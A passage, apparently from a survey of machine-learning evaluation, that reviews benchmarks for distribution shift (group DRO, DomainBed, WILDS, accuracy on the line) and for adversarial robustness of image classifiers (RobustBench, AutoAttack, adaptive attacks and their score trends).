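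At first the method hardly worked. Sagawa and colleagues also tried it on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which the task is to recognise blond hair and the rare group is blond men. With standard settings, group DRO and ERM both got 41.1% accuracy on the worst group. The networks were large enough to classify nearly every training image correctly, including the rare ones, and made their errors only on new images. The loss was therefore close to zero in every training group, including the worst, which left almost nothing for training to correct.

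Sagawa and colleagues therefore stopped the networks from memorising the training set, either by penalising large weights far more heavily than usual or by ending training early. On Waterbirds the heavy penalty lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 21.3%, because a network that cannot fit every image lowers its average loss most by fitting the common groups. With the same penalty, group DRO reached 84.6%. Adding a term $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, which gives small groups more weight in training, raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 90.5% but lowered its average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

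The table gives their results after a wider search over settings. It includes a simpler alternative, upweighting, which samples every group equally often. In MultiNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are the misleading cue.

| Dataset | Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ERM | 97.0% | 63.7% |
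| | Upweighting | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| | Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | ERM | 94.9% | 47.8% |
| | Upweighting | 92.9% | 83.3% |
| | Group DRO | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | ERM | 82.8% | 66.4% |
| | Upweighting | 81.2% | 64.8% |
| | Group DRO | 81.4% | 77.7% |

On Waterbirds, group DRO gained almost 28 points in worst-group accuracy but lost 3.5 points in average accuracy. A leaderboard sorted by average accuracy would have ranked it last on that dataset. Upweighting achieved most of the gain on the two image datasets but did worse than ERM on MultiNLI, because a group's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to learn.

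The Waterbirds figures slightly overstate how well the method works. Sagawa and colleagues chose settings using a validation set in which they had split each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds to get stable measurements. They warned that tuning would be noisier with a validation set as imbalanced as the training data, which is what most people would have.

### DomainBed and the strength of ordinary training

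Group DRO was designed for groups that are present in the training data. In *domain generalisation*, a harder problem, the model trains on several *domains*, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and must then work on a domain it has never seen. Researchers had published dozens of algorithms for this by 2020, but they had tested them on different datasets with different networks. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine methods, including ERM and group DRO, in a common software testbed called DomainBed, whose first version had seven image datasets.

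| Dataset | What differs between domains |
|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | how often a digit's colour agrees with its label |
| Rotated MNIST | the angle of handwritten digits |
| PACS | style: art, cartoon, photograph or sketch |
| VLCS | the photograph collection the image comes from |
| Office-Home | art, clip art, product picture or photograph |
| Terra Incognita | the location of a wildlife camera |
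| DomainNet | six styles of picture |

DomainBed hides one domain, trains on the others and tests on the hidden one. It does this for every domain in turn and averages the results. Each algorithm also has settings, such as the learning rate or the strength of a penalty, and someone has to choose among the networks that different settings produce. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules for this choice:

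1. Set aside part of the data from each training domain and choose the network that does best on it.
2. Leave out each training domain in turn, train on the rest, and choose the settings that do best on average on the domain left out.
3. Choose the network that does best on images from the hidden test domain.

They drew 20 random settings for each algorithm and test domain and repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total. The table gives accuracy averaged over the seven datasets.

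| Rule for choosing | ERM | Best of the other eight | Worst of the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data from the training domains | 67.0% | 67.2% | 65.5% |
| One training domain left out | 63.8% | 64.7% | 61.1% |
| Data from the test domain | 68.9% | 69.4% | 68.2% |

No algorithm beat ERM by more than one point under any rule. Group DRO was the worst of the nine under the first rule. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's ERM also beat the best earlier published result on the four datasets where they made that comparison. They attributed this to a larger network (ResNet-50, where most earlier work used ResNet-18), strong data augmentation and careful tuning, and noted that other methods might improve with the same changes. Their results showed that earlier papers had compared their algorithms with weak versions of ordinary training, not that the algorithms were useless.

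DomainBed's main score is an average over domains, and the ranking changes if methods are scored by their worst domain instead. The next table gives worst-domain accuracies, taken from the per-domain results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz list for their ERM and the earlier record holder.

| Dataset | Average, earlier record | Average, ERM | Worst domain, earlier record | Worst domain, ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
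| Rotated MNIST | 97.2% | 98.0% | 93.0% | 95.6% |
| PACS | 84.5% | 85.7% | 78.6% | 78.0% |
| VLCS | 75.9% | 77.4% | 67.6% | 63.3% |
| Office-Home | 65.5% | 67.5% | 52.3% | 53.4% |

ERM has the highest average on all four datasets but the highest worst-domain score on only two. The difference on PACS is small enough to be chance. On VLCS, the earlier method is more than four points better on the worst domain, even though ERM had the advantage in network and tuning. Researchers who cared most about the worst domain would have had less reason to conclude that ordinary training was enough.

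### Choosing a model with the test domain in view

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz refused to count the third rule as valid benchmarking, even though it uses different images to choose the network and to score it. Domain generalisation aims for good performance in a domain for which no labelled data is available. Anyone who had such data could train on it, and a method with unlimited access to the test domain could do the same while still being called domain generalisation. To limit this, they allowed each algorithm only 20 evaluations on the test domain, one for each hyperparameter setting, and fixed the length of training in advance.

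Colored MNIST shows how much the rule can matter. It divides handwritten digits into two categories and colours them red or green. A quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so a network that uses only the digits' shape can reach at most 75% accuracy. Colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one domain, 80% in the second and 10% in the third. If the third is the test domain, a network that uses only colour is 80 to 90% accurate in the training domains and 10% accurate in the test domain.

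*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) is meant for such cases. It penalises a network when the best final classifier differs between domains, which should discourage it from using colour. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose networks by their accuracy on the training domains, IRM got 51.8% on Colored MNIST and ERM got 52.0%. When they chose by accuracy on the test domain, IRM got 70.2% and ERM got 58.5%. A paper that tuned IRM on the test domain but ERM on the training domains would report a gain of 18 points, while tuning both on the training domains would show no gain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz noted that some earlier papers did not describe how they chose their settings, so those papers may have used test data.

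The 70.2% means that IRM did produce good networks, but the training domains gave no way to recognise them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that an algorithm is incomplete until its inventors specify how to choose its settings. Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) addressed this in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*. They estimated the misleading features of each training image, such as its colour, and paired the image with another that had similar misleading features but the opposite label. Colour doesn't predict the label in the resulting validation set, so the set doesn't favour networks that rely on colour. With training batches balanced in the same way, they reported 71.2% on Colored MNIST without using the test domain. They measured this themselves, but used DomainBed's protocol. They also noted that many theoretically motivated methods had failed to improve on ERM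 under that protocol.

### WILDS and its ten headline scores

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz questioned how realistic some of their own datasets were. They pointed out that someone who wanted a program to recognise cartoons would collect labelled cartoons, and they suggested hospitals and cities as more realistic domains. WILDS, the collection that Koh and colleagues released in December of the same year, has domains of this kind. Koh and colleagues worked with specialists in each application and set three conditions for including a dataset: the shift had to lower the accuracy of standard models substantially, it had to reflect a real use, and the training data had to come from enough labelled domains for an algorithm to learn from.

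The 2021 version of WILDS has ten datasets. Some test the model on new domains, such as a hospital that contributed no training slides. CivilComments includes every group in training and tests whether the model does well on each. Other datasets combine the two. Each dataset's headline score depends on its intended use, so WILDS has no single way of summarising failures.

| Dataset | Task | Headline score | Kind |
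|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | name the animal in photographs from new cameras | F1 score averaged over species | average |
| Camelyon17 | find tumours in slides from a new hospital | accuracy | average |
| RxRx1 | identify a cell's genetic treatment in new experimental batches | accuracy | average |
| OGB-MolPCBA | predict lab results for molecules of new structure | precision averaged over 128 tests | average |
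| GlobalWheat | locate heads of wheat in new countries | accuracy averaged over imaging sessions | average |
| CivilComments | recognise toxic comments | lowest accuracy on toxic or non-toxic comments over eight identities | worst group |
| FMoW | classify land use in later satellite images | accuracy in the worst region | worst group |
| PovertyMap | estimate wealth in new countries | lower of the urban and rural correlations | worst group |
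| Amazon | predict star ratings from new reviewers | 10th-percentile reviewer | percentile |
| Py150 | complete code from new projects | accuracy on class and method names | average |

Three of the ten scores use the result for the worst group, one uses a percentile and six are averages. Some of the averages still give weight to rare cases. One averages the F1 score over species, so an endangered animal with a few dozen photographs counts as much as a common one. The F1 score combines the share of a species' photographs that the model finds with how often it is right when it names that species. But errors at a new camera count the same as errors anywhere else, even if the model fails completely there.

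Koh and colleagues measured how much a shift lowers accuracy by comparing against a baseline score. Accuracy on new data from the training domains can be a misleading baseline. If the training wheat comes from Europe and the test wheat from North America, the North American fields might be denser and harder to count, even for a model trained there. For four of the ten datasets, they therefore kept the test images fixed and trained a second model on a mixture that included some data from the test domains. The drop between the two models then comes from the missing training data. For the other six, they used simpler comparisons, such as average accuracy against worst-group accuracy. On iWildCam and Py150, they did compare with new data from the training domains, because they had divided many cameras and projects at random and expected the two sides to be equally hard.

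The next table gives the comparison score and the headline score for ERM, followed by scores for three algorithms designed for shifts. CORAL penalises differences between domains in the mean and covariance of the network's features. Scores are percentages except on PovertyMap, where they are correlations.

| Dataset | ERM, comparison | ERM, shifted | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
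| iWildCam | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1 | 39.8 | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 34.4 | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| GlobalWheat | 63.3 | 49.6 | | | 47.9 |
| CivilComments | 92.2 | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| FMoW | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| PovertyMap | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Amazon | 71.9 | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
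| Py150 | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

On GlobalWheat, the ERM figure to compare with group DRO's is 51.2, because the comparison with a mixed training set required a slightly different test set. Some differences are small enough to be noise. On Camelyon17, repeated runs of ERM had a standard deviation of 6.4 points.

CivilComments was the only dataset on which a specialised algorithm clearly beat ERM. Group DRO raised the worst-group score there by 14 points, to 22 points below ERM's average accuracy. CORAL and IRM also improved the score, but Koh and colleagues traced this to their implementation, which showed the networks more examples from the rare groups. Group DRO scored below ERM on the other nine datasets, which all test on domains absent from training.

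The WILDS and DomainBed results therefore agree about ERM but differ on how best to choose a network. For WILDS, Koh and colleagues chose settings on a separate validation set of shifted data, such as photographs from cameras that appear in neither the training set nor the test set. This worked at least as well as choosing on the training domains. For DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found that holding out one training domain for this purpose worked worse. Koh and colleagues suggested that the number of domains might explain the difference. Leaving out one of 323 cameras changes the training data very little, whereas leaving out photographs in PACS removes one of four very different styles.

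WILDS cannot be used to estimate how often distribution shifts reduce performance, because Koh and colleagues selected datasets where they did. They left out several others, including Amazon and Yelp reviews that changed over time, because many of the drops were modest. They also rejected a dataset of police stops in New York. Models did much worse on some racial groups and locations, but training specifically on those groups did not help, so the difference came from noisier data rather than a shift.

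### What has raised the scores since

*Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* added unlabelled data to eight of the ten datasets. The reasoning was that such data is often available before labels are; a hospital, for example, can supply slides long before anyone has marked the tumours on them. Many methods that used this data did no better than ordinary training. The clear gains came on Camelyon17 and FMoW, from methods that relied heavily on data augmentation.

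Larger models raised scores more than methods such as CORAL did. Wizwand's *Multiclass Classification on iWildCam WILDS 2.0 (OOD)*, an aggregator's table and not the official WILDS leaderboard, lists results dated between late 2022 and August 2023. A repeat of the ERM baseline scored 33.3, and the better of two combinations of CORAL with other techniques scored 34.6. ERM on a much larger network, ViT-L, scored 41.4. FLYP, a way of adapting large image-and-text models to a new task, had the highest score, 46.

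That is close to the 47.0 that the original ERM model scored on its own cameras, but the gap may not have closed, because the larger network would presumably also do better on familiar cameras. The ranking shows that models have improved at recognising animals. It would need a second column, with accuracy on the old cameras, to show that they lose less when the camera changes. Koh and colleagues provided data for this comparison on most of the datasets.

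### Accuracy on the line

Taori and colleagues had found that a model's standard accuracy largely determines its accuracy on new photographs, so they measured effective robustness as the distance from a fitted line. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues found the same pattern on variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, on an object-position estimation task, and on FMoW and iWildCam from WILDS. Changing a model's design, settings, amount of training data or length of training moved it along the line but rarely off it.

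They offered a simple model in which such a line would appear. Suppose there are two categories, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and each example's features are $y\mu$ plus random noise of size $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ is right with probability

$$\mathrm{acc}_1=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now let the shift multiply the signal $\mu$ by $\alpha$ and the noise by $\gamma$. Then

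$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_2)=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_1)$$

for every choice of $\theta$. On axes stretched by $\Phi^{-1}$, all linear classifiers lie on one line. If the shift halves the ratio of signal to noise, a classifier with 97.7% accuracy falls to 84.1%, and one with 84.1% falls to 69.1%. The better classifier remains better, and nobody can choose weights that resist the shift more than others do.

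The linear relationship between standard accuracy and accuracy under shift depends on the shift changing noise equally in all directions. If noise grows more in some directions than in others, two classifiers with equal standard accuracy can differ in accuracy after the shift, because they may rely on different directions. Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations in some cases, including some synthetic corruptions in CIFAR-10-C and the hospital slides of Camelyon17. Accuracy at the old hospitals is therefore a much less reliable guide for choosing a tumour detector than accuracy on past satellite images is for choosing a land-use classifier for next year's images.

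### Are the benchmarks misspecified?

When models' accuracies before and after a shift fall on a straight line, the first can be used to predict the second. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) treated this line as a warning that a benchmark may be a poor test of domain generalisation algorithms. Many of these algorithms are meant to stop models from using *spurious cues*, features such as a bird's background that go with the right answer in training but may not do so elsewhere. To test such an algorithm, they argued, a benchmark must include a shift under which a model that uses only stable features does better than one that also uses the spurious cue.

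An ordinary drop in accuracy does not guarantee this, as a small example shows. A classifier has two features with independent noise of size 1. The stable feature has a signal of strength 1 everywhere, while the spurious one has strength 1 in training and strength $c$ in the test. The best classifier for the training data weights the two features equally, and its test accuracy is $\Phi\big((1+c)/\sqrt2\big)$. A classifier that uses only the stable feature gets $\Phi(1)$, or 84.1%, in both training and test.

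| Strength of the spurious cue in the test | Uses both features | Uses only the stable feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 92.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 85.6% | 84.1% |
| 0 | 76.0% | 84.1% |
| −1 (reversed) | 50.0% | 84.1% |

When the spurious cue keeps half its strength, the classifier that relies on it loses more than six points, which the benchmark would record as a serious failure under shift, but it still ranks above the classifier that ignores the cue. The classifier that ignores the cue scores higher only when the cue's strength falls below about 0.41.

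If a benchmark meets the condition, ignoring the cue lowers ordinary accuracy and raises shifted accuracy, so the two should not rise together across models. Salaudeen and colleagues concluded that a strong positive correlation between these accuracies is a sign that a benchmark is unsuitable for this purpose, and that most popular benchmarks show one. ERM's success on those benchmarks would then be weak evidence about whether removing spurious cues is worthwhile.

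In DomainBed, when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz selected models by their accuracy on the test domain, IRM averaged 69.2% over the seven datasets, slightly ahead of ERM's 68.9%. IRM's lead comes entirely from Colored MNIST, where the link between color and label reverses in one domain. Without that dataset, IRM would trail ERM by almost two points. The average hides this difference because it combines one dataset that tests for reliance on a cue with six that may mostly test something else.

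A line can also appear because of which models someone plots. If every model was trained in the ordinary way, they might all rely on the same cue about equally and differ only in general quality. They could then fall on a line even where a different kind of model would do much better. A line is therefore good grounds for suspicion, but proof would require a model known to ignore the cue.

The benchmarks can also be defended as measures of accuracy after a realistic change. Koh and colleagues required a large drop in performance, a real use and varied training data, and none of these criteria requires a cue to reverse. If the cue keeps half its strength at the next hospital, a model that uses it will make fewer mistakes there and should rank higher on the benchmark. But the benchmark should not be taken as evidence that models have stopped relying on such cues, or that they would be safe at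 a hospital where the cue reverses.

### Groups that nobody listed

These benchmarks made comparisons stricter. Before DomainBed, a researcher could report progress by comparing a new method with a small, poorly tuned network. Afterwards the new method had to beat a well-trained network using empirical risk minimization (ERM) under the same rule for choosing settings, and most did not. WILDS found much the same on data from real applications. Users cannot easily check robustness for themselves, so exposing the failed claims was worth training DomainBed's 45,900 networks.

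A worst-group score sets a minimum accuracy for any mixture of the listed groups, but not for a group outside the list. Sagawa and colleagues tested a mild version of this problem on CelebA by withholding the gender label. They gave group DRO a related attribute, whether the person wore lipstick, and four irrelevant ones such as smiling and eyeglasses, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when the method had the right groups and 37.8% for ERM. An approximate list can be very useful, but someone still had to suspect that gender mattered and supply a related attribute. Sagawa and colleagues left shifts beyond the listed groups to future work.

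Some failures appear only when two changes happen together. In FMoW, Koh and colleagues found no difference in accuracy between regions on images from the same years as the training data, but they did find a gap on later images. A team that checked every region before releasing its model would have missed that gap.

CivilComments has the most carefully drawn list of groups in WILDS: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. The list omits disability, so a moderation program could reject every polite comment that mentions a disability and none of the listed identities without changing its worst-group score.

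## 2020–2026: RobustBench and the ranking of worst-case robustness

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, presented AutoAttack as a test that anyone could run on a new defence without tuning the attack. They ran it on more than 50 models from 35 recent papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported in all but two cases, and more than 10% lower for 13 models. RobustBench, which opened later that year, made AutoAttack the basis of a public ranking.

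### Four attacks in sequence

AutoAttack begins with two versions of projected gradient descent (PGD), the step-by-step attack that Madry and colleagues used in adversarial training. In ordinary PGD the user chooses the step size, and a bad choice can make a vulnerable network look robust. Both versions in AutoAttack use Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD, which adjusts the step size automatically. It starts with steps of $2\epsilon$, twice the largest allowed change to a pixel, and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the highest loss found has stopped rising, it halves the step size and returns to the image with the highest loss so far. The only setting left to choose is the number of steps, which AutoAttack fixes at 100.

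The two versions differ in the loss they try to raise. One uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss. A network gives each category $i$ a raw score $z_i$ and turns the scores into probabilities $p_i=e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the cross-entropy is $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct category. When $p_y$ is almost 1, the gradient of this loss shrinks to zero and the attack stalls. Multiplying every score by a large constant is enough to cause this, although it changes none of the network's answers. Defensive distillation had resisted attacks in much the same way. Croce and Hein therefore added a loss that ignores the scale of the scores, the *difference of logits ratio*:

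$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}},$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Suppose a network with three categories gives the correct one a score of 10 and the others 7 and 4. The ratio is $-3/6=-0.5$, and it is still $-0.5$ if someone multiplies all three scores by 100. The probability of the correct category, however, goes from 0.95 to a number that a computer cannot distinguish from 1. AutoAttack uses a variant of this loss that aims at nine wrong categories in turn.

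The other two attacks are FAB and Square Attack. FAB looks for the smallest change to the image that alters the network's answer, whereas PGD looks for the highest loss within the limit. Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes square patches of the image at random, keeps the changes that bring the network closer to an error, and can query the network up to 5,000 times. A defence therefore cannot stop Square Attack by hiding its gradients, but the attack is usually weaker than a gradient attack that works.

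AutoAttack runs the four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, and the final score is the share of images that survive all of them. This score is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might break more images. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof, and few networks come with a useful one. Carlini's website has a copy of the CIFAR-10 ranking from early 2024, titled *Initial Query*, that includes one network with a proven robust accuracy of at least 32.24%. AutoAttack gave it a score of 32.64%, so the true figure lies between the two. But that network classifies only 44.73% of ordinary images correctly, and the ranking gives no lower bound for the networks at the top.

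### The rules of entry

Croce and colleagues run AutoAttack on submitted models themselves. A new entry needs a public paper and the trained network, which its makers may share privately. The threat models are fixed, so an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of the brightness range on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and by up to 4/255 on ImageNet. A second CIFAR-10 ranking limits the Euclidean size of the whole change to 0.5. RobustBench also has a *model zoo*, a collection of more than 80 networks that anyone can load with two lines of code. Before the model zoo, researchers tested new attacks mostly on two well-known defended networks, and some attacks may have become specialised in breaking those two.

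RobustBench has separate rankings for common corruptions such as fog. No attacker chooses these corruptions, so each model is scored by its accuracy averaged over corruption types and severities. The adversarial rankings instead use the worst case for each image.

RobustBench has two safeguards against a misleading AutoAttack score. AutoAttack gives a warning if Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so its success where the other attacks failed suggests that the gradients were unreliable. The leaderboard also lists the lowest accuracy that anyone has found for each model with any attack, and ranks the models by that number.

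RobustBench excludes three kinds of classifier:

1. Classifiers whose gradient with respect to the image is zero, for example because they round the pixels to a few levels. Gradient attacks then have nothing to follow, and gradient-free attacks are weaker.
2. Classifiers with a random component. Their gradients are noisy and their answer to the same image may vary, so even the definition of robust accuracy changes.
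3. Classifiers that solve an optimisation problem for each image before answering, which makes it very hard or very expensive to compute a gradient through the whole process.

Croce and colleagues argued that defences with these features usually make attacks harder without making the network much more robust, and that testing them properly requires an attack built for each one. They preferred a reliable ranking to an open one. They admitted that the exclusions could bias the ranking and promised to lift the restrictions if someone found a standard test for these defences.

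Designers who follow RobustBench's rules get an independent score that can be compared directly with everyone else's, so they don't have to persuade reviewers that their own attack was strong enough. The rules exclude methods that use randomness, so designers of those methods have to make their case through adaptive attacks. This is a loss because some methods that come with a proof of robustness rely on randomness. The rules also affect what people choose to work on. In 2021 the best entries were all improved versions of adversarial training. Adversarial training may be the best method, but the ranking can't show this because it excludes some rival methods.

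### What the standard attacks missed

The exclusions did not remove the need for adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen defences they examined, which came from leading machine learning conferences. The inventors had already tried adaptive attacks on the defences themselves, as the 2019 guidelines recommended. Tramèr and colleagues built a separate attack for each defence and found no single strategy that would have worked on all of them.

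One of the thirteen, *k-winners-take-all*, keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the image switches signals on and off, so the gradient at any one point says little about what happens nearby. The scores of this defence fell with each better attack:

| Test | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The inventors' own evaluation | 52.4% |
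| AutoAttack | 18.50% |
| Square Attack with 30 restarts | 7.40% |
| Tramèr and colleagues' attack, on another network with the same defence | 0.16% |

AutoAttack disproved most of the claimed robustness without expert help, but an uninformed reader could still mistake the remaining score for modest robustness. Croce and colleagues designed the warning flag after seeing this case.

A later entry shows what could have happened without the flag and the extra column. It was the network that held the record in 2021, at 66.56%, with an added component based on differential equations. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.28%, which would have put it in first place even in early 2024. Adversarial images made on the original network then lowered its accuracy to 64.20%, below the original network's.

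These two are the only flagged entries among the 95 in *Initial Query*. For the others, the best outside attack lowered AutoAttack's figure by at most 0.37 points. That is encouraging but weaker evidence than it looks, because the two columns are identical in most rows, which may only mean that nobody has submitted a stronger attack.

### From 66.56% to 75.28%

The CIFAR-10 record was 65.87% in late 2020, when RobustBench was new, and 66.56% in March 2021. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) and *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) set the last two records in the table.

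| Year | Robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% | better augmentation, with extra real photographs |
| 2023 | 70.69% | 93.25% | 50 million synthetic images from a better generator |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% | a modified network design, also with 50 million synthetic images |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% | a larger network and 500 million training samples |
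| 2024 | 75.28% | 93.63% | a filter inserted into the 73.71% network |

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) used the ranking. When the study was published in July 2026, the ranking listed 98 CIFAR-10 models, none published after 2024, and the highest score was still 75.28%.

Most of the gains came from data. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and a network can learn to resist attacks on those without resisting attacks on new ones. The ranking includes several versions of one large network, WideResNet-70-16, that differ mainly in their training data. Trained on CIFAR-10 alone, it reached 57.14% robust accuracy. Adding one million synthetic images raised this to 64.20%, and 100 million raised it to 66.10%. A better image generator then raised it to 70.69% with only 50 million images. The training recipes also changed between these results, so data may not account for the whole 13.5-point gain.

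Larger networks also scored higher. One team trained three networks with the same 100 million synthetic images, and the smallest scored 58.50%, the middle one 63.38% and the largest 66.10%. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues, separated the effect of size from that of training time in vision transformers, a different kind of network. The baseline network scored 71.31%. A larger network scored 72.17%, the baseline network with three times as much training scored 72.52%, and a larger network with five times as much training scored 74.97%. That last network did not beat the record, but it classified 95.76% of ordinary images correctly, two points more than the record holder.

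Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far this could go. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images from seven generators, then fitted a formula to the loss under attack:

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B'}{D^{\beta}}+E'.$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. $B'$ and $E'$ also depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, while $E'$ stays the same.

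According to the formula, the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its training data. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger one. But the formula also predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic images. Matching human performance would take an estimated $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time.

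Amini and colleagues added their gain without any further training. Just before each of the network's activation functions, they inserted a filter that replaces a signal $a$ by its average $\mu$ if the two are close:

$$a'=\begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a-\mu|\le\alpha\sigma,\\ a & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The average and the standard deviation $\sigma$ come from the training images, and $\alpha$ sets the width of the filter. They reasoned that small variations around the average carry little information about the image but can be exploited by an attacker. The filter raised robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28% and lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.05 points.

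The filter also blocks the gradient wherever it acts, and features like this made earlier defences look better than they were. Amini and colleagues acknowledge the masking, but report that the filter also helps against attacks that use no gradients, and that an adaptive attack with full knowledge of it lowered accuracy only slightly. Those results make a collapse unlikely. However, Amini and colleagues ran the tests themselves, and the gain is only 1.57 points, so a somewhat better attack could remove much of it.

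### When the attack changes the right answer

Robust accuracy is measured on the assumption that an attack doesn't change an image's correct label. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this assumption on the 2,629 test images for which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified each attacked image, and the three people then classified the originals. The people classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly, a clearly lower share than for the originals. Some attacked images no longer showed any clear object, and others seemed to show a different object from the original.

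An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four people classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule 727 images were invalid, and leaving them out raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. If the people had also recognised every image that the network got right, they would have scored 90.46% on the full set, close to the level at which the formula flattens out.

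So part of the gap between the record and 100% does not measure weakness in the network. The estimate is rough because it rests on three people who all worked on the project. The score of 79.49% is also generous because it excludes any image for which AutoAttack produced an invalid version. Another perturbation might fool the network on the same image while leaving the object recognisable, but AutoAttack does not look for one. Bartoldson and colleagues proposed requiring attacks to keep the image valid, which would need a definition of validity that a program can check.

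Critics had mostly complained that the small-perturbation limit was too narrow, but a limit of 8/255 on 32-by-32-pixel images is also too wide in some cases.

### What a score of 75% means for security

At 66.56% robust accuracy, an attacker with full knowledge of the network could cause an error on about one image in three. At 75.28%, it is about one in four, including the 6.4% of images that the network misclassifies without any attack. Such a score is not enough to show that a system is secure. If an attacker wants to get one banned picture through a filter and has five to choose from, each with a 75.28% chance of being caught, at least one will get through 76% of the time. With ten pictures, the chance rises to 94%. Croce and colleagues say that a good score does not guarantee that a model is safe in use.

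The average over images also doesn't show which images fail. Croce and colleagues measured robust accuracy for each category and found large differences, with especially low accuracy on deer under small changes to every pixel. These differences tended to shrink as overall robust accuracy rose, though some training methods widened them.

Making a network robust lowers its accuracy on ordinary images, but papers on defences seldom show by how much because they rarely report the accuracy of a comparable undefended network. Bunzel calculated the loss for the models on RobustBench. The 98 CIFAR-10 models average 87.49% on ordinary images, 12 points below the best undefended network. They average 7.6 points below undefended networks of the same or a similar design. The inexact matches weaken that comparison, but the gap is about the same, 7.9 points, for the 41 models with an exact match. On ImageNet,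 the average gap with matched designs is 8.5 points.

Whether this price is worth paying depends on how many images come from attackers. The best undefended network is right on 99.5% of ordinary images and, like other undefended networks, would presumably fail on nearly all attacked ones. The record holder is wrong on 6.4% of ordinary images and 24.7% of attacked ones. If $q$ is the share of images that someone has attacked, the defended network makes fewer errors when

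$$0.064(1-q)+0.247q<0.005(1-q)+q,$$

which is when $q$ is above about 7%. Few systems face that many attacks. A defence can still be worthwhile below that level if an error caused by an attacker does much more harm than an ordinary one, as it would in a malware scanner.

### More than one threat model

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) built *MultiRobustBench* to test defences against many kinds of attack at once. They tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack, including pixel changes under several different limits, spatial distortions and colour changes. Each type had 20 strengths, for a total of 180 attacks. Average performance across these attacks had improved, but every model did worse than random guessing against its worst attack.

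The average and the worst case therefore supported opposite conclusions about the same models, as they had in the dispute over DEEPSEC. The worst-case score depends on the list of attacks as much as the average does, since a single extreme setting can reduce it to zero, even if that setting distorts the images more than any real attacker would want. Still, no defence in the test resisted every attack on the list.

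*Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking under limits on the largest pixel change, the Euclidean size of the change and its total size. According to the paper, this exposes worst-case failures that a test under one limit misses. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) keeps the usual kind of limit but reports accuracy at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, which shows how quickly a network's accuracy falls as the attacker is allowed larger changes.

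### Asking for most perturbations

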